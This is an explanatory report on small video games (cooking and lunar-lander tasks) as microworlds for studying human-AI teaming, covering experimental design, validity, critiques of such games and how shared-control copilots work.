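# Simple Games as Microworlds for Studying Human-AI Teaming: What They Capture and Where They Mislead

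## What is a microworld, and how are small games used to study human-AI teams?

A microworld is a small simulated task that keeps selected features of a real task and that an experimenter can fully control and record. Researchers use microworlds, often simple video games, to study human-AI teaming, in which people and AI systems depend on each other to reach a shared goal. In typical games, a person lands a spacecraft with an AI copilot or cooks soup with an AI chef. Much of what researchers know about how people work with AI partners comes from such games.

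In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) recruited 25 adults to play a cooking game with an AI through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each volunteer opened a link in a web browser, read a consent page and answered a few questions about age, education and experience with Overcooked, the commercial cooking game the task draws on. In a cartoon kitchen, the volunteer moved one chef with the arrow keys and picked things up or put them down with the space bar, while an AI controlled the other chef. The kitchen allowed three dishes: lettuce with onion, potato with broccoli, or tomato with carrot. Each dish needed one ingredient from the volunteer's side of the kitchen and one from the AI's side, so neither could finish alone. They could not send each other messages. Within 40 seconds, the volunteer had to either guess from the AI's movements which dish it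 had started, or start one and see whether the AI joined in.

After practicing with simple rule-following partners, the volunteer plays four rounds of five such episodes, two rounds with each of two AI partners. The volunteer earns $2.50, plus 62.5 cents for every round in which all five dishes reach the serving station. After each round, the volunteer answers eight questions on seven-point scales. Six come from the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire, and the other two are about how proactive the partner was and how well it adapted.

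The volunteers delivered the dish in 79.6% of episodes with the AI that Biswas and colleagues had trained against adaptive partners, and in 52.0% with an AI trained with an earlier method, PACE. They also rated the new AI as more adaptive (4.42 against 2.56) and more proactive (4.24 against 2.92), although with only 25 people the difference in proactiveness was not statistically significant.

### Teammates and tools

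Hughes and Habli (2026) describe human-AI teaming in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* as one or more humans and one or more AI systems working together interdependently toward a shared goal. Interdependence is the degree to which one member's actions depend on, or make possible, another's, and it is mainly what distinguishes a teammate from a tool. A spelling checker is a tool because a writer can finish a letter without it, whereas the volunteer in the cooking game needs the other chef to finish a salad.

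Many researchers also look for some autonomy, meaning that the AI has some freedom to choose its own actions. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied both tests in selecting the 133 papers it reviews. People had to work directly with a relatively autonomous agent toward a shared goal. It excluded studies in which people merely used an AI-supported tool.

Other researchers define teaming more strictly. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, draw on research into all-human teams and argue that social elements are central. The scoping review *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* describes a range from co-existence through cooperation and collaboration to teaming, which combines the closest interdependence with a social bond among the members. A volunteer who spends a few minutes with an AI chef hardly meets that definition.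 This report uses the looser definition, interdependent work toward a shared goal, which does cover the cooking game. Some cases are still hard to classify. For example, a program that recommends an answer for a person to accept or reject may be treated as a tool in one paper and a teammate in another.

### Two origins of the word

The term "microworld" has one origin in early AI and another in psychology. Minsky and Papert used "micro-worlds" in a section heading, alongside "narrative" and "understanding", in their *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* (1970), written for the research agency of the US Department of Defense. They used the term again in their *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (1971). The best-known microworld of that period was the blocks world, a table-top of real or simulated toy blocks that a program had to recognise,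 describe or stack. It was attractive because it was simple enough for a program to hold all the relevant facts, but the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised this simplicity and denied that success there would extend to the everyday world.

The blocks world was used to test a program, but psychologists built small worlds to test people. *Dynamic systems as tools for analysing human judgement* (Funke, 2001) traces this work to two European researchers. Donald Broadbent ran experiments with very simple systems, such as a sugar factory that the participant had to control. Dietrich Dörner, disappointed by how poorly intelligence tests predicted everyday problem-solving, put people in charge of Lohhausen, a simulated town with more than 2,000 variables.

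Funke argues that two properties set such systems apart from ordinary puzzles. One is connectivity, meaning that the variables depend on each other. The other is dynamics, meaning that the system changes over time. A miniature system from Funke's article shows both. The player sets two inputs, *A* and *B*, and tries to steer two outputs, *Y* and *Z*, without seeing the rules that link them:

next *Y* = 2*A*

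next *Z* = 3*A* − 2*B* + 0.5*Y* + 0.9*Z*

Suppose both outputs start at zero, and the player sets *A* to 10 for one turn and then leaves both inputs at zero. *Y* jumps to 20 and *Z* to 30. On the next turn *Y* drops to 0, but *Z* rises to 37 with no new input, because its new value is half of the old *Y* (10) plus nine-tenths of the old *Z* (27). Cooking games are similar. An onion in the pot changes what the other chef should do next, and the soup keeps cooking while both chefs stand still.

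Psychologists call the study of such tasks dynamic decision-making. Gonzalez, Vanyukov and Martin (2005), in *The Use of Microworlds to Study Dynamic Decision Making*, accept that bringing it into the laboratory makes it somewhat less realistic. Researchers hoped the loss would be worthwhile. Dörner and Brehmer (1993) expressed that hope in the subtitle of *Experiments with computer-simulated microworlds*, which compares laboratory work to "narrow straits" and field research to a "deep blue sea", and presents microworlds as a way to avoid both. Games with AI partners inherit both traditions because researchers use them to test the person and the program at the same time.

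### The parts of a game experiment

Researchers who design a game experiment on teaming choose its rules, partner, communication channel, conditions to compare and outcome measures. Changing any of these can alter the result.

AI researchers usually write the rules as a cooperative Markov game. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, give the standard form. The game has a set of possible states (who stands where, what is in each pot), a set of actions, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state once both players have acted. It also has a starting position, a time limit and a reward, *R*, that both players share. How well two players do together is their expected total reward:

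E[ Σ *R*(*s*, *a*, *b*) ]

Here *s* is the state, *a* and *b* are the two players' actions, the sum runs over every time step, and E is the average over chance events. The result is a single number for the pair, which doesn't show who did what.

A game's time limit affects what a study can show. Zhang and colleagues stopped each game after 200 time steps. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) used 2,400 steps, or four minutes, while many earlier cooking studies used 400 or 600. The researchers chose the longer game to see whether a team adapts during play, which a very short game may not reveal, and to reduce the effect of luck on the score.

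Researchers have to choose more than a training method when they pick an AI partner, because the same method can produce AIs with different habits when run from different random starting points. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained eight AIs with each method and drew one at random for each volunteer, so that one unusually good AI could not make its method look better than it was. They also paired their AIs with a human proxy, a program that imitates a human player and stands in for people in training or testing.

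Small games tend to limit how players communicate, often by design. In the study by Biswas and colleagues, players could signal only through movement. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players give each other hints under strict rules. Researchers can also study the communication channel itself. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), one group of players received written explanations from the AI, another heard spoken ones, and a control group got none.

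That experiment compared separate groups, and random assignment made it likely that the groups were alike at the start. The alternative is to have every player play with every partner, as Zhang and colleagues did when 73 volunteers each played with six AI partners in random order. This design needs fewer people because each person serves as their own comparison, but practice and fatigue from one game can affect the next. The Hanabi experiment in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) combined features of both designs. Each of its 241 participants played four games with one AI and four with another, with the two AIs and their order chosen at random.

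Researchers take outcome measures from the game and from the players. The software records the score and can log every move. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) also counted how often the two chefs bumped into each other. Players fill out questionnaires about workload, trust, how smoothly the collaboration went, or how likeable and intelligent their partner seemed. In the Hanabi experiment, players also answered seven questions comparing their two AI teammates.

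### From laboratory task to field study

Small games sit partway along a scale of abstraction. The most abstract tasks have almost no content. DDMLab's *Research* page, from a decision-making laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a task in which people repeatedly choose between two options and learn the payoffs only by trying them. Such a task isolates one mental process and often has no partner. Small games add a partner, a changing situation and some time pressure.

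Full commercial games offer richer tasks and a ready supply of skilled players, but *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023), a technical report on testbeds, lists several drawbacks. (A testbed is the software, task and measuring tools that researchers use to run a series of teaming experiments.) Licences may restrict what researchers can do with a game or publish about it, and researchers may not be able to modify the game. A complex game also takes a long time to learn, and until players are competent, their poor play can hide any effect of the experiment.

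Simulators reproduce the roles and procedures of a particular job. In one widely used simulator, a pilot, a navigator and a photographer take reconnaissance photographs from a simulated uncrewed aircraft, and one of the three may be an AI. Field studies are the most realistic method because researchers observe people doing their actual work, but the researchers can rarely hold conditions steady or repeat the same emergency with a different AI.

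How common games are depends on the type of research. Hughes and Habli found that 17 of 54 experimental studies of human-AI teams used commercial game environments. Their count excludes papers about building AI systems, which use small games much more often. Zhang and colleagues report that over 700 papers use Overcooked to study zero-shot coordination, the ability to work well with a partner never met in training.

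The teams are usually small as well. Michigan Engineering's *A common language to describe and assess human-agent teams* (2025) reports on a review of 103 testbeds. Of these, 58 paired one human with one agent, and only eight combined several humans with several agents. In *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 104 studies and saw a shift since 2020 from demonstrations in controlled settings to applied ones with higher stakes, although gaming remained one of the larger areas.

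### Kinds of validity

Researchers use several kinds of validity to judge whether a study's conclusions are sound, because the study's place on this scale doesn't settle that. An experiment can do well on one kind and badly on another.

Construct validity is whether a measure captures what it is named after, such as teamwork or trust. In the *State Blocking* experiment, players rated the statement "The AI partner and I coordinated well as a team" from 1 to 7. A player who agrees may mean that the two divided the work sensibly, or only that the soups came out on time. The questionnaire in *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) has separate items on whether the partner contributed to delivering the soups and whether it responded to the player's attempts to work together. A fast AI that ignored the player could get the highest rating for contribution and the lowest for response.

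An experiment has internal validity if what the experimenter changed caused the difference in results. People get better at a game as they play, so if every volunteer had played with the new AI last, practice alone might explain its higher score. *State Blocking* guarded against this by varying the order of the partners across players. It also hid which training method produced each partner, so that players' expectations could not bias their ratings.

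External validity is whether a finding holds for other people, AI systems, tasks, settings and outcomes. It can fail even within the same game. Zhang and colleagues tested AIs that had each learned in a single kitchen, and found that they failed to coordinate with unfamiliar AI partners in 100 new kitchens of the same game. Funke had a related worry that when every psychology laboratory builds its own microworld, it becomes unclear whether a finding reflects what the experimenter changed or some peculiarity of the task.

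Psychological fidelity is the degree to which a simulation makes people use the same mental processes as the real task, regardless of how it looks. For example, a rescue worker may have to infer from a robot's movements which room it will search next. The cartoon kitchen of Biswas and colleagues looks nothing like a collapsed building, but it also makes people infer a partner's intention from movement and commit before they are certain. A photorealistic building in which the robot announced every plan in advance would not require that inference. Researchers have to test whether people make it in the same way in the kitchen, without danger or professional training.

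The term "ecological validity" causes confusion because researchers use it in at least three senses. Some mean that the task resembles real life, which is roughly how Funke uses it when describing the appeal of simulated factories and towns. Others mean that the results hold in real life. The psychologist Egon Brunswik, who introduced the term, used it more narrowly for how reliably a cue that a person can perceive indicates a fact they cannot perceive directly. In a cooking game, that would be how well a chef's turn toward the onions predicts that the chef is about to fetch one. In this report, ecological validity means the part of external validity that concerns real working settings. A realistic appearance is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

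## Why study teamwork in a small game rather than at work?

Suppose a fire service wants to know whether an AI that suggests which room to search next helps its crews. Comparing crews that use the AI with crews that don't is difficult because the crews that volunteer for new equipment may already be better, no two fires are alike, and serious fires are rare. Researchers also couldn't responsibly switch the AI off during a rescue to see how the crew copes. A small game lacks the danger, the training and the building, but it lets researchers avoid each of these problems.

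### What the experimenter gains

In a game, researchers can assign partners at random, so keen volunteers don't all end up with the new AI. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) describes two free software tools for building such games and running them in a web browser, and the browser tool can randomly assign each player automatically. The paper's two demonstration studies show why random assignment matters. In one, 23 people each played 20 rounds of a soup-cooking game with an AI, and in the other, 18 pairs of people played the same game together. Only the human pairs improved steadily. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that the AI could do most of the cooking alone, which hid whatever the people learned. That may be right, but they recruited the two groups separately, so the groups may have differed from the start. They present the studies as demonstrations of the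 software rather than as findings about psychology.

A game also lets researchers give every player exactly the same task. The software generates chance events from a random seed, a starting number that fixes the whole sequence, so every player can get the same kitchen and the same luck. The rounds still diverge if one player turns left where another turned right, because the AI then responds differently, but the researcher knows that the players caused the difference.

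The log of every move can show who did what. In the study with the AI, the number of dishes per round hardly changed over 20 rounds, but the log showed that people carried a growing share of them to the serving area themselves. The log doesn't show why people changed, which is one reason researchers combine logs with other records. *The use of microworlds in the study of dynamic decision making across cultures* (2012) discusses studies that used both log files and recordings of people thinking aloud.

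At work, it is often hard to tell how well a team could have done. If a crew brings six people out of a building, nobody may know whether a better-coordinated crew would have brought out nine. In the cooking game, two copies of McDonald and Gonzalez's AI delivered about 7.5 dishes per round, and human-AI pairs delivered substantially fewer. A better pair might beat 7.5, since that is only what one trained AI achieved. But in a small enough game, a program can compute the highest possible score by working backwards from the last move.

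Researchers can also stage failures without hurting anyone. *Microworld Experimentation with Teams* (Cooke and Gorman, 2013) lists scripted scenarios as a typical feature of microworlds. A script could freeze the AI chef at the same second of the same round for every player, and the only consequence would be a late soup.

A small game also makes it practical to train the AI partner. An AI that learns by trial and error may need millions of practice moves, which no workplace could supply. On a single graphics card, McDonald and Gonzalez's kitchen runs at up to 5.6 million steps per second when 1,024 copies run at once, against about 3,400 for the original version of the game. A billion steps therefore take about three minutes instead of more than three days, not counting the computation for learning. This lets a research group train many partners and compare them.

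Finally, people can learn a simple game in minutes. McDonald and Gonzalez's sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and each player earned at most $3. Some small games are harder to learn. McDonald and Gonzalez tested a volleyball game in the same way and found that players hardly improved over the course of 30 points, which they attributed to the game's precise timing and unintuitive physics.

### How repeated rounds reveal a small effect

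A worked example shows how much repetition helps. Take 23 players and 20 rounds, as in the cooking study, but suppose that each person plays ten rounds with AI A and ten with AI B, in random order. The remaining numbers are invented. B truly adds half a dish per round, and three kinds of variation obscure this:

- People differ in skill, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 2 dishes.
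- The same person's score varies from round to round by 1.5 dishes.
- Some people benefit from B more than others, by 0.5 dishes.

For each person, the researcher subtracts the average score with A from the average score with B. A skilled player scores high with both, so skill cancels out. What remains is the variation in benefit, plus the round-to-round variation, which shrinks because each average covers ten rounds. The variance (the standard deviation squared) of one person's difference is

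0.5² + 2 × 1.5² / 10 = 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.70

Averaging over 23 people gives a standard error, the typical error of the final estimate, of

√(0.70 / 23) ≈ 0.17 dishes

The true effect of 0.5 is almost three times as large, and a study like this would detect it roughly four times in five.

Now suppose that eight crews carry out one real mission each, four with A and four with B, and that the missions happen to have the same scale and the same variation as the game. Skill no longer cancels. Even if every crew benefits equally from B, the standard error is

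√(2 × (2² + 1.5²) / 4) ≈ 1.77 dishes

This is more than three times the effect. Using the same crews twice helps, but not enough. The last column of the table shows the range of effects, two standard errors either way, that would be compatible with each study's data if the study happened to estimate the effect correctly at 0.5.

| Design | Standard error | Compatible effects |
|---|---|---|
| 23 players, ten rounds with each AI | 0.17 | 0.15 to 0.85 |
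| Four crews, one mission with each AI | 1.09 | −1.7 to 2.7 |
| Eight crews, one mission each | 1.77 | −3.0 to 4.0 |

To match the precision of the game with single missions by different crews, the fire service would need about 410 missions with each AI.

However many rounds each player played, the standard error would not fall below about 0.10, because the 23 players benefit from B to different degrees and only more players can average that out. The 460 rounds therefore can't be treated as if they came from 460 people. The calculation also assumes that the random order keeps practice from favouring either AI. Even a precise measurement of the half-dish difference in the kitchen game would not give the fire service an estimate of what the same AI would do for a crew.

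### Testing a theory is not forecasting

Critics often fault laboratory experiments for that gap. *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983), by the psychologist Douglas Mook, answers that many experimenters never intended to generalise from their laboratory to real life, so it makes little sense to fault them for failing to.

An experimenter may instead want to test a theory by checking whether something it predicts happens in the laboratory. Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, illustrates the logic with a wet road. If the road is wet because it has rained, the leaves at the top of a ten-metre tree beside it should be wet too. The leaves look nothing like the road, but they are a better test than the streets of a nearby town, which look much more like it, because someone could have washed both the road and the streets. Chow concludes that insisting on resemblance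 can weaken an experiment, and that Mook may have conceded too much by treating artificial findings as merely acceptable.

The theory implies that a certain observation will appear under a certain condition. If the condition holds and the observation doesn't appear, the theory is false. If it does appear, the theory could be true, but so could a rival theory. A researcher might think that people coordinate better with a partner whose next move they can predict. To test this, the researcher could build two equally fast AI chefs, one with a fixed routine and one that varies its routine, and count how often players collide with each. If players collide just as often with the predictable chef, that is evidence against the theory, however little the kitchen resembles a workplace. The researcher also has to check that players noticed the routine, because a defender of the theory could reply that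 they didn't.

Mook's other main point was that an artificial experiment can show what *can* happen, even if it rarely does. For example, if people in one kitchen reliably do worse with a more capable AI, then a more capable AI doesn't always make a better partner, however often this happens at work. Mook added that artificiality sometimes strengthens a generalisation. If people misjudge what an AI can do even in a kitchen with one recipe and everything in view, the complexity of real work can't be the whole explanation. This reasoning needs care in games that ban talking, since a misunderstanding between chefs might disappear if one of them could ask a question.

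Forecasting a deployment is a different aim, which Chow, following Mook, compares to early agricultural research. Someone testing a fertiliser wants to know whether it will raise yields on farms, so the soil and seeds in the trial have to represent those on the farms. A fire service choosing an AI likewise needs to know how much this AI will help its own crews and how often it will fail, so the differences between the kitchen and a burning building matter a great deal.

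*Beyond External Validity* (Calder, Phillips and Tybout, 1983) took a position close to Mook's in a debate about consumer research. It argued that external validity matters less than other kinds of validity when the aim is to test a theory. For example, the collision experiment would be a poor test in any setting if the predictable chef also happened to be faster.

Testing a theory still involves some generalisation, though. Yarkoni, in *Induction is not optional (if you’re using inferential statistics)*, rejects the view that psychologists only deduce predictions from theories and check them. Induction means reasoning from particular observations to general statements, and on Yarkoni's view anyone who uses inferential statistics is already doing it. In the worked example, researchers can use the standard error to generalise from the 23 players to people like them. They can't use it to generalise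 to other kitchens or other AIs, because the example had one kitchen and two AIs. A theory about predictable partners is meant to apply more widely, so a fair test needs several kitchens and several AIs of each kind. Researchers can use Mook's defence to justify not showing that a kitchen resembles a workplace, but they still need to show that the result holds in more than one kitchen.

### The case from psychology

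Psychologists who built microworlds hoped for more than Mook's defence requires. According to Funke, Dörner and Brehmer argued that simulated factories, hospitals and governments could be faithful to reality and still let the experimenter control the important factors. These two goals conflict. When a simulated town has thousands of variables, players' towns soon differ so much that it is difficult to compare them. A cooking game with a few pots keeps players comparable but reproduces much less of reality. Gonzalez and her colleagues acknowledged this trade-off more openly and accepted some loss of realism.

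Banaji and Crowder (1989), in *The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory*, defended laboratory control by asking readers to imagine physics without vacuums or chemistry without test tubes. The comparison works well for testing theories but less well for predicting how teams will perform at work. A physicist who has measured a fall in a vacuum can calculate the effect of air resistance, but nobody has a formula for how danger or professional training would change the result of a cooking game.

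In *The Richest Paradigm You're Not Using*, Munneke and Corbett (2026) urge cognitive scientists to study people playing commercial video games, which they value for their richness rather than their simplicity. Every player can be given the same level, and people want to play, so researchers don't have to persuade bored volunteers to make an effort. Someone running an empire in the strategy game *Age of Empires* has to remember several plans, look several moves ahead and keep switching between tasks, which Munneke and Corbett regard as real planning and memory.

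They support the point with an experiment in which people who didn't normally play video games practised either *Medal of Honor*, a fast shooting game, or the puzzle game *Tetris*. Only the *Medal of Honor* group improved markedly on tests of visual attention. This is good evidence that a game can exercise the mental processes that psychologists study. But the tests were themselves laboratory tasks, and the experiment didn't involve working with an AI partner.

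Researchers usually can't access a commercial game's software, so Munneke and Corbett suggest recording the screen, tracking players' eyes and timing their reactions frame by frame. They present commercial games as an addition to laboratory work, and accept that questions about exact mental mechanisms still belong in the laboratory. The lack of access is a serious drawback for teaming research, because researchers can't compare two AI partners without being able to replace one with the other.

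### Dreyfus and the blocks world

Hubert Dreyfus criticized small worlds in *From micro-worlds to knowledge representation* (1981). He argued that much of the difficulty in everyday life lies in knowing which facts matter. In a 1998 lecture at the University of Houston, he discussed a common-sense rule about presents, roughly that people don't want another of something they already have. The rule fails for dollar bills, marbles and cookies. Those exceptions have exceptions too, such as a person who already has too many marbles.

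The blocks world avoided this difficulty because, as Dreyfus described it, programmers had decided in advance which few features could be relevant. On this view, a program could stack blocks perfectly without solving even an easy part of the problem of understanding the world.

A related difficulty is scale. Early AI programs solved easy problems, but *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1988) describes evidence that the computation they needed would grow exponentially as problems became more complex. For example, ten yes-or-no facts can combine in 1,024 ways, and 50 can combine in more than a thousand trillion.

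General-purpose AI systems now handle problems for which nobody listed the relevant facts in advance. This makes any broad pessimism about AI outdated, but not Dreyfus's narrower point, because developers didn't build these systems by combining blocks worlds. The main advances came from neural networks, which Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought researchers had abandoned too early.

His argument was also about what a program's success proves about the program. A researcher who studies how people adjust to an AI chef doesn't have to claim that the chef understands cooking. The human player has ordinary common sense, and the experiment can reveal something about that person even if the AI has no information about anything outside the game's kitchen.

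Part of the objection still applies to teaming. The designer of a cooking game decides what the AI chef can notice and what can go wrong, so researchers can stage only failures that somebody has thought of. At work, an AI may overlook something its designers never considered, and its human partner may be the only one who could catch it. Researchers can use a game to show that a particular failure confuses people, but they can't conclude from a long run of successful rounds that the partnership is safe, because the game may leave out the events that would cause it to fail.

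### The objection from naturalistic decision-making

Researchers in naturalistic decision-making study how experienced people decide in demanding real settings, often by observing or interviewing them. Their doubts about laboratory studies are more about the participants than the program. In *Decision Making in Action*, the book that grew out of the movement's first workshop, Klein, Orasanu and colleagues (1993) complained that decision experiments did not represent the settings where people would have to apply the theories.

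The book opens with a fire commander who sees through a basement window that a laundry chute is burning and sends his crew to the first and second floors with hoses. The crew report that the fire has already spread above them. The commander then sees smoke coming from the eaves and realizes that the fire has reached the top floor. He calls for another unit, stops trying to put the fire out and orders a room-by-room search. Everyone gets out, but the fire destroys the inside of the building.

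Judith Orasanu and Terry Connolly argue in that chapter that traditional research concentrated on what they call the decision event, in which one person looks over a fixed set of options, weighs the consequences and chooses. The commander had to work out what was happening while the situation changed, he changed his goal halfway through, and he never had a fixed set of options.

Klein and colleagues list four key features of naturalistic decisions: continually changing conditions, real-time reactions to those changes, ill-defined goals and tasks, and knowledgeable people. A cooking game usually has the first two, so part of their criticism of simpler experiments doesn't apply to it. It usually lacks the other two, because the goal is simply to deliver as many soups as possible and most players are beginners. Researchers who study naturalistic decisions also stress stakes and organisation,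 which are hard to reproduce. A fire commander is responsible for lives and works within a chain of command, while McDonald and Gonzalez's players risked a bonus of at most $1.50.

One reason to use a game is that researchers can test ideas from the field in a laboratory. Naturalistic researchers hold that experts decide quickly because they recognise a situation and do what worked before. Gonzalez and Quesada examined this kind of recognition in a laboratory study of dynamic decisions. Players can gain some experience inside a game, so a researcher can watch recognition develop from the beginning. This tests whether recognition works as the theory says, but a practised player still has much less experience than a firefighter with twenty years on the job.

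Another reply is that missing realism may matter less than it appears to. Berkowitz and Donnerstein (1982), in *External validity is more than skin deep*, argued that whether laboratory results generalise depends more on the meaning people give to the situation than on its surface realism. A player who takes responsibility for a teammate in a simple game may behave more like a worker than someone who clicks through a photorealistic fire simulation only for the fee. Berkowitz and Donnerstein also stressed that whether a result generalises is an empirical question, so neither researchers nor critics can assume they know how much the missing stakes matter.

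Neither reply justifies using games for forecasting. The objection doesn't rule out the other two aims, but a theory about experts has to be tested on experts, and a failure seen in beginners may never occur in a trained crew. Field research is better for finding out what matters in the first place. An observer might notice that commanders stop listening to an AI when they are under pressure, but at a real fire the pressure rises just as the AI's advice becomes less reliable. In a game, researchers can vary the two separately to find out which makes players stop listening. The fire service would still need a trial with its own crews to learn how many more people the AI would help them find.

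## What have lunar-lander games shown about sharing control with an AI?

In a lunar-lander game, a person and an AI share control of one small spacecraft, which means they both steer it at once. Many papers call this shared autonomy. The person is the pilot, and the AI is the copilot, which adjusts or replaces the pilot's commands. The pilot can't avoid the effects of a bad copilot, because only one set of commands reaches the engines.

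### The game

Most of these studies use Lunar Lander, a free two-dimensional version of a game that Atari developed in 1979. The pilot sees the craft from the side, with uneven ground below it and two flags marking the landing site. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the pilot six commands: steer left, steer right or don't steer, each with the main engine on or off. A round ends when the craft crashes, flies out of bounds or comes to rest, or after 1,000 steps, which take 20 seconds at 50 steps per second.

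The engines change the craft's speed and tilt, which in turn change its position. A craft drifting right keeps drifting after the pilot releases the key, until a push to the left stops it. The main engine pushes toward the top of the craft, so braking while the craft is tilted also pushes it sideways.

Most people find lunar-lander games very hard. In *Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023), 119 students played 30 practice rounds each. On average they landed successfully in 10.5% of rounds, and most never landed successfully at all. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) attributes the difficulty to the game's physics, the fast reactions it demands and its limited controls.

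A trained AI has none of these problems. At every step it receives eight exact numbers giving the craft's position, velocity, tilt and rate of turn, and whether each leg is touching the ground. It can also practise for as long as its developers like. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024) trained an expert AI for up to three million steps, and it landed in every test round.

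An AI copilot that can land well on its own doesn't need a human pilot, so researchers leave the landing site out of its inputs. Only the pilot then knows where to land, though the copilot is still better at landing. This setup is artificial in the game, but it represents a real problem, because a drone can have excellent flight control and no information about what its operator wants to look at.

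### How the copilot chooses an action

The copilot built by Reddy and colleagues makes a fresh decision at every step:

1. It estimates the value of each of the six actions, meaning the total future reward to expect after taking it. A neural network makes the estimate from the craft's state and the pilot's current command, which is the copilot's only clue to where the site is.
2. It discards every action whose value is too far below the best one.
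3. From those left, it executes the action most similar to the pilot's command.

In symbols, the copilot executes

arg max *f*(*a*, *h*) over all actions *a* with *Q*′(*a*) ≥ (1 − α) max *Q*′

Here *h* is the pilot's command, and *f* counts how many of the command's two parts, steering and main engine, match the action *a*. *Q*′ is the estimated value of an action minus that of the worst action, so the worst action always has a value of zero. The tolerance α is between 0 and 1.

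Suppose the craft is falling fast, and the pilot steers left with the main engine off. With invented values, the copilot might have these options:

| Action | Value | *Q*′ | Parts shared with the pilot's command |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, engine on | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| Left, engine on | 10 | 80 | 1 |
| Right, engine on | −10 | 60 | 0 |
| Left, engine off (the pilot's command) | −40 | 30 | 2 |
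| No steering, engine off | −60 | 10 | 1 |
| Right, engine off | −70 | 0 | 1 |

With α at 0.6, an action needs a *Q*′ of at least 40. Only the three actions with the engine on qualify, and the copilot picks "left, engine on" because it is closest to the pilot's command. The craft moves left as commanded, and the copilot adds the braking. With α at 0.8, the minimum drops to 20, so the pilot's command qualifies and the craft keeps falling. With α at 0.1, only the best action qualifies, so the copilot takes it whatever the pilot commands. In this situation, the copilot decides alone when α is below 0.2, the two compromise from 0.2 up to 0.7, and the pilot's command is carried out unchanged from 0.7 upward.

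A copilot that always took the best action would often ignore the pilot. Reddy and colleagues wanted to avoid that because people steer by watching what their commands do, and they steer worse when their commands have no effect.

Because the rule compares each action with the range from worst to best, the copilot would do exactly the same if all six values were a hundred times smaller. The pilot's command would then lose 0.7 points instead of 70, and the copilot would still override it. Reddy and colleagues chose this form so that the rule wouldn't depend on the scale of the rewards, but it can take control away from a pilot whose mistake hardly matters.

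### Simulated pilots

Reddy and colleagues first tested the copilot with simulated pilots. They trained an AI pilot that could see the landing site and landed successfully in 72% of rounds, then handicapped it in two ways. The "laggy" pilot repeats its previous action 85% of the time, to imitate slow reactions. The "noisy" pilot takes a random action 30% of the time, to imitate wrong key presses. They also wrote a "sensor" pilot that steers toward the site but never fires the main engine.

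| Pilot | Success alone | Success with copilot | Crashes alone | Crashes with copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laggy | 15% | 28.7% | 75% | 18.6% |
| Noisy | 15% | 24.0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| Sensor | 0% | 6.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| None | – | 2.6% | – | 15.6% |

The copilot prevented many crashes, but only some of those flights landed at the site. The best tolerance was about 0.5 for the laggy and noisy pilots and 0 for the sensor pilot, whose commands show where to go but are useless for flying.

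A copilot trained with the sensor pilot helped that pilot far more than copilots trained with other pilots did. The choice of training partner made little difference for the laggy pilot, which succeeded 29% of the time with a copilot trained alone and 31% of the time with one trained with the laggy pilot itself. This suggested that training the copilot alone first, then adjusting it to a particular person, could save people's time.

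### Twelve people and a game made easier

Reddy and colleagues had 12 people each fly 30 rounds alone and 30 with a copilot, with the order balanced across players. The standard game was too difficult, so they made the craft's legs sturdier. They set α to 0.6 by judgement. Whenever a player pressed nothing, α fell to 0 and the copilot flew alone.

All 12 players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less with the copilot. Compared with the copilot alone, the teams reached the landing site more often but also crashed more often.

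The simulations suggest a reason for the extra crashes. Without a pilot, the copilot neither landed at the site nor crashed in about 82% of rounds. A copilot with no information about the site can stay safe by hovering or settling somewhere else, but a person who wants to land at a particular spot has to go there even when the approach is awkward. The copilot's crash rate is therefore low partly because it usually didn't make the landing that the task required.

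Players found the copilot particularly helpful for avoiding crashes, but somewhat inconsistent and too aggressive in steadying the craft, which slowed the descent.

### Four people and a real drone

The same paper includes a trial with a physical drone in an indoor flight room. Four people had 30 seconds to land it on a pad with its camera pointing at one of four objects, such as a red chair or a door. They could see only through the drone's camera. The copilot received the pad's position but not the choice of object. Reddy and colleagues had trained the copilot in a simulation with no wind and perfect sensors before adjusting it to each person.

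People rarely reached the pad on their own but did so consistently with the copilot. As in the game, the team succeeded more often than the copilot alone but also crashed more. A "crash" meant landing off the pad or leaving the flight area.

The trial had only four participants, and Reddy and colleagues call the evidence mainly anecdotal. They also divided control differently than in the game. They set α to 1 while the person pressed a key and to 0 otherwise, so the person and the copilot took turns, whereas in the worked example they compromise on a command. People turned the camera toward the object, then let go of the controls and left the flight to the copilot. The trial shows that a copilot trained in simulation can help fly a real machine, but it doesn't show that an intermediate tolerance works on one. Motion-capture cameras around the room also supplied the drone's exact position,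 which few real landing sites could offer.

### Copilots that correct as little as possible

Later researchers looked for copilots that leave more to the pilot. Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, replaced the on-off commands with continuous thrust and had the copilot add a correction to it:

executed command = pilot's command + correction

They trained the copilot to make the smallest corrections that would keep a general safety score above a threshold. The score penalises crashing and leaving the screen but doesn't depend on the landing site, so the same copilot should help with any goal. They tested this with a second task, Lunar Reacher, in which the pilot flies to a target in mid-air.

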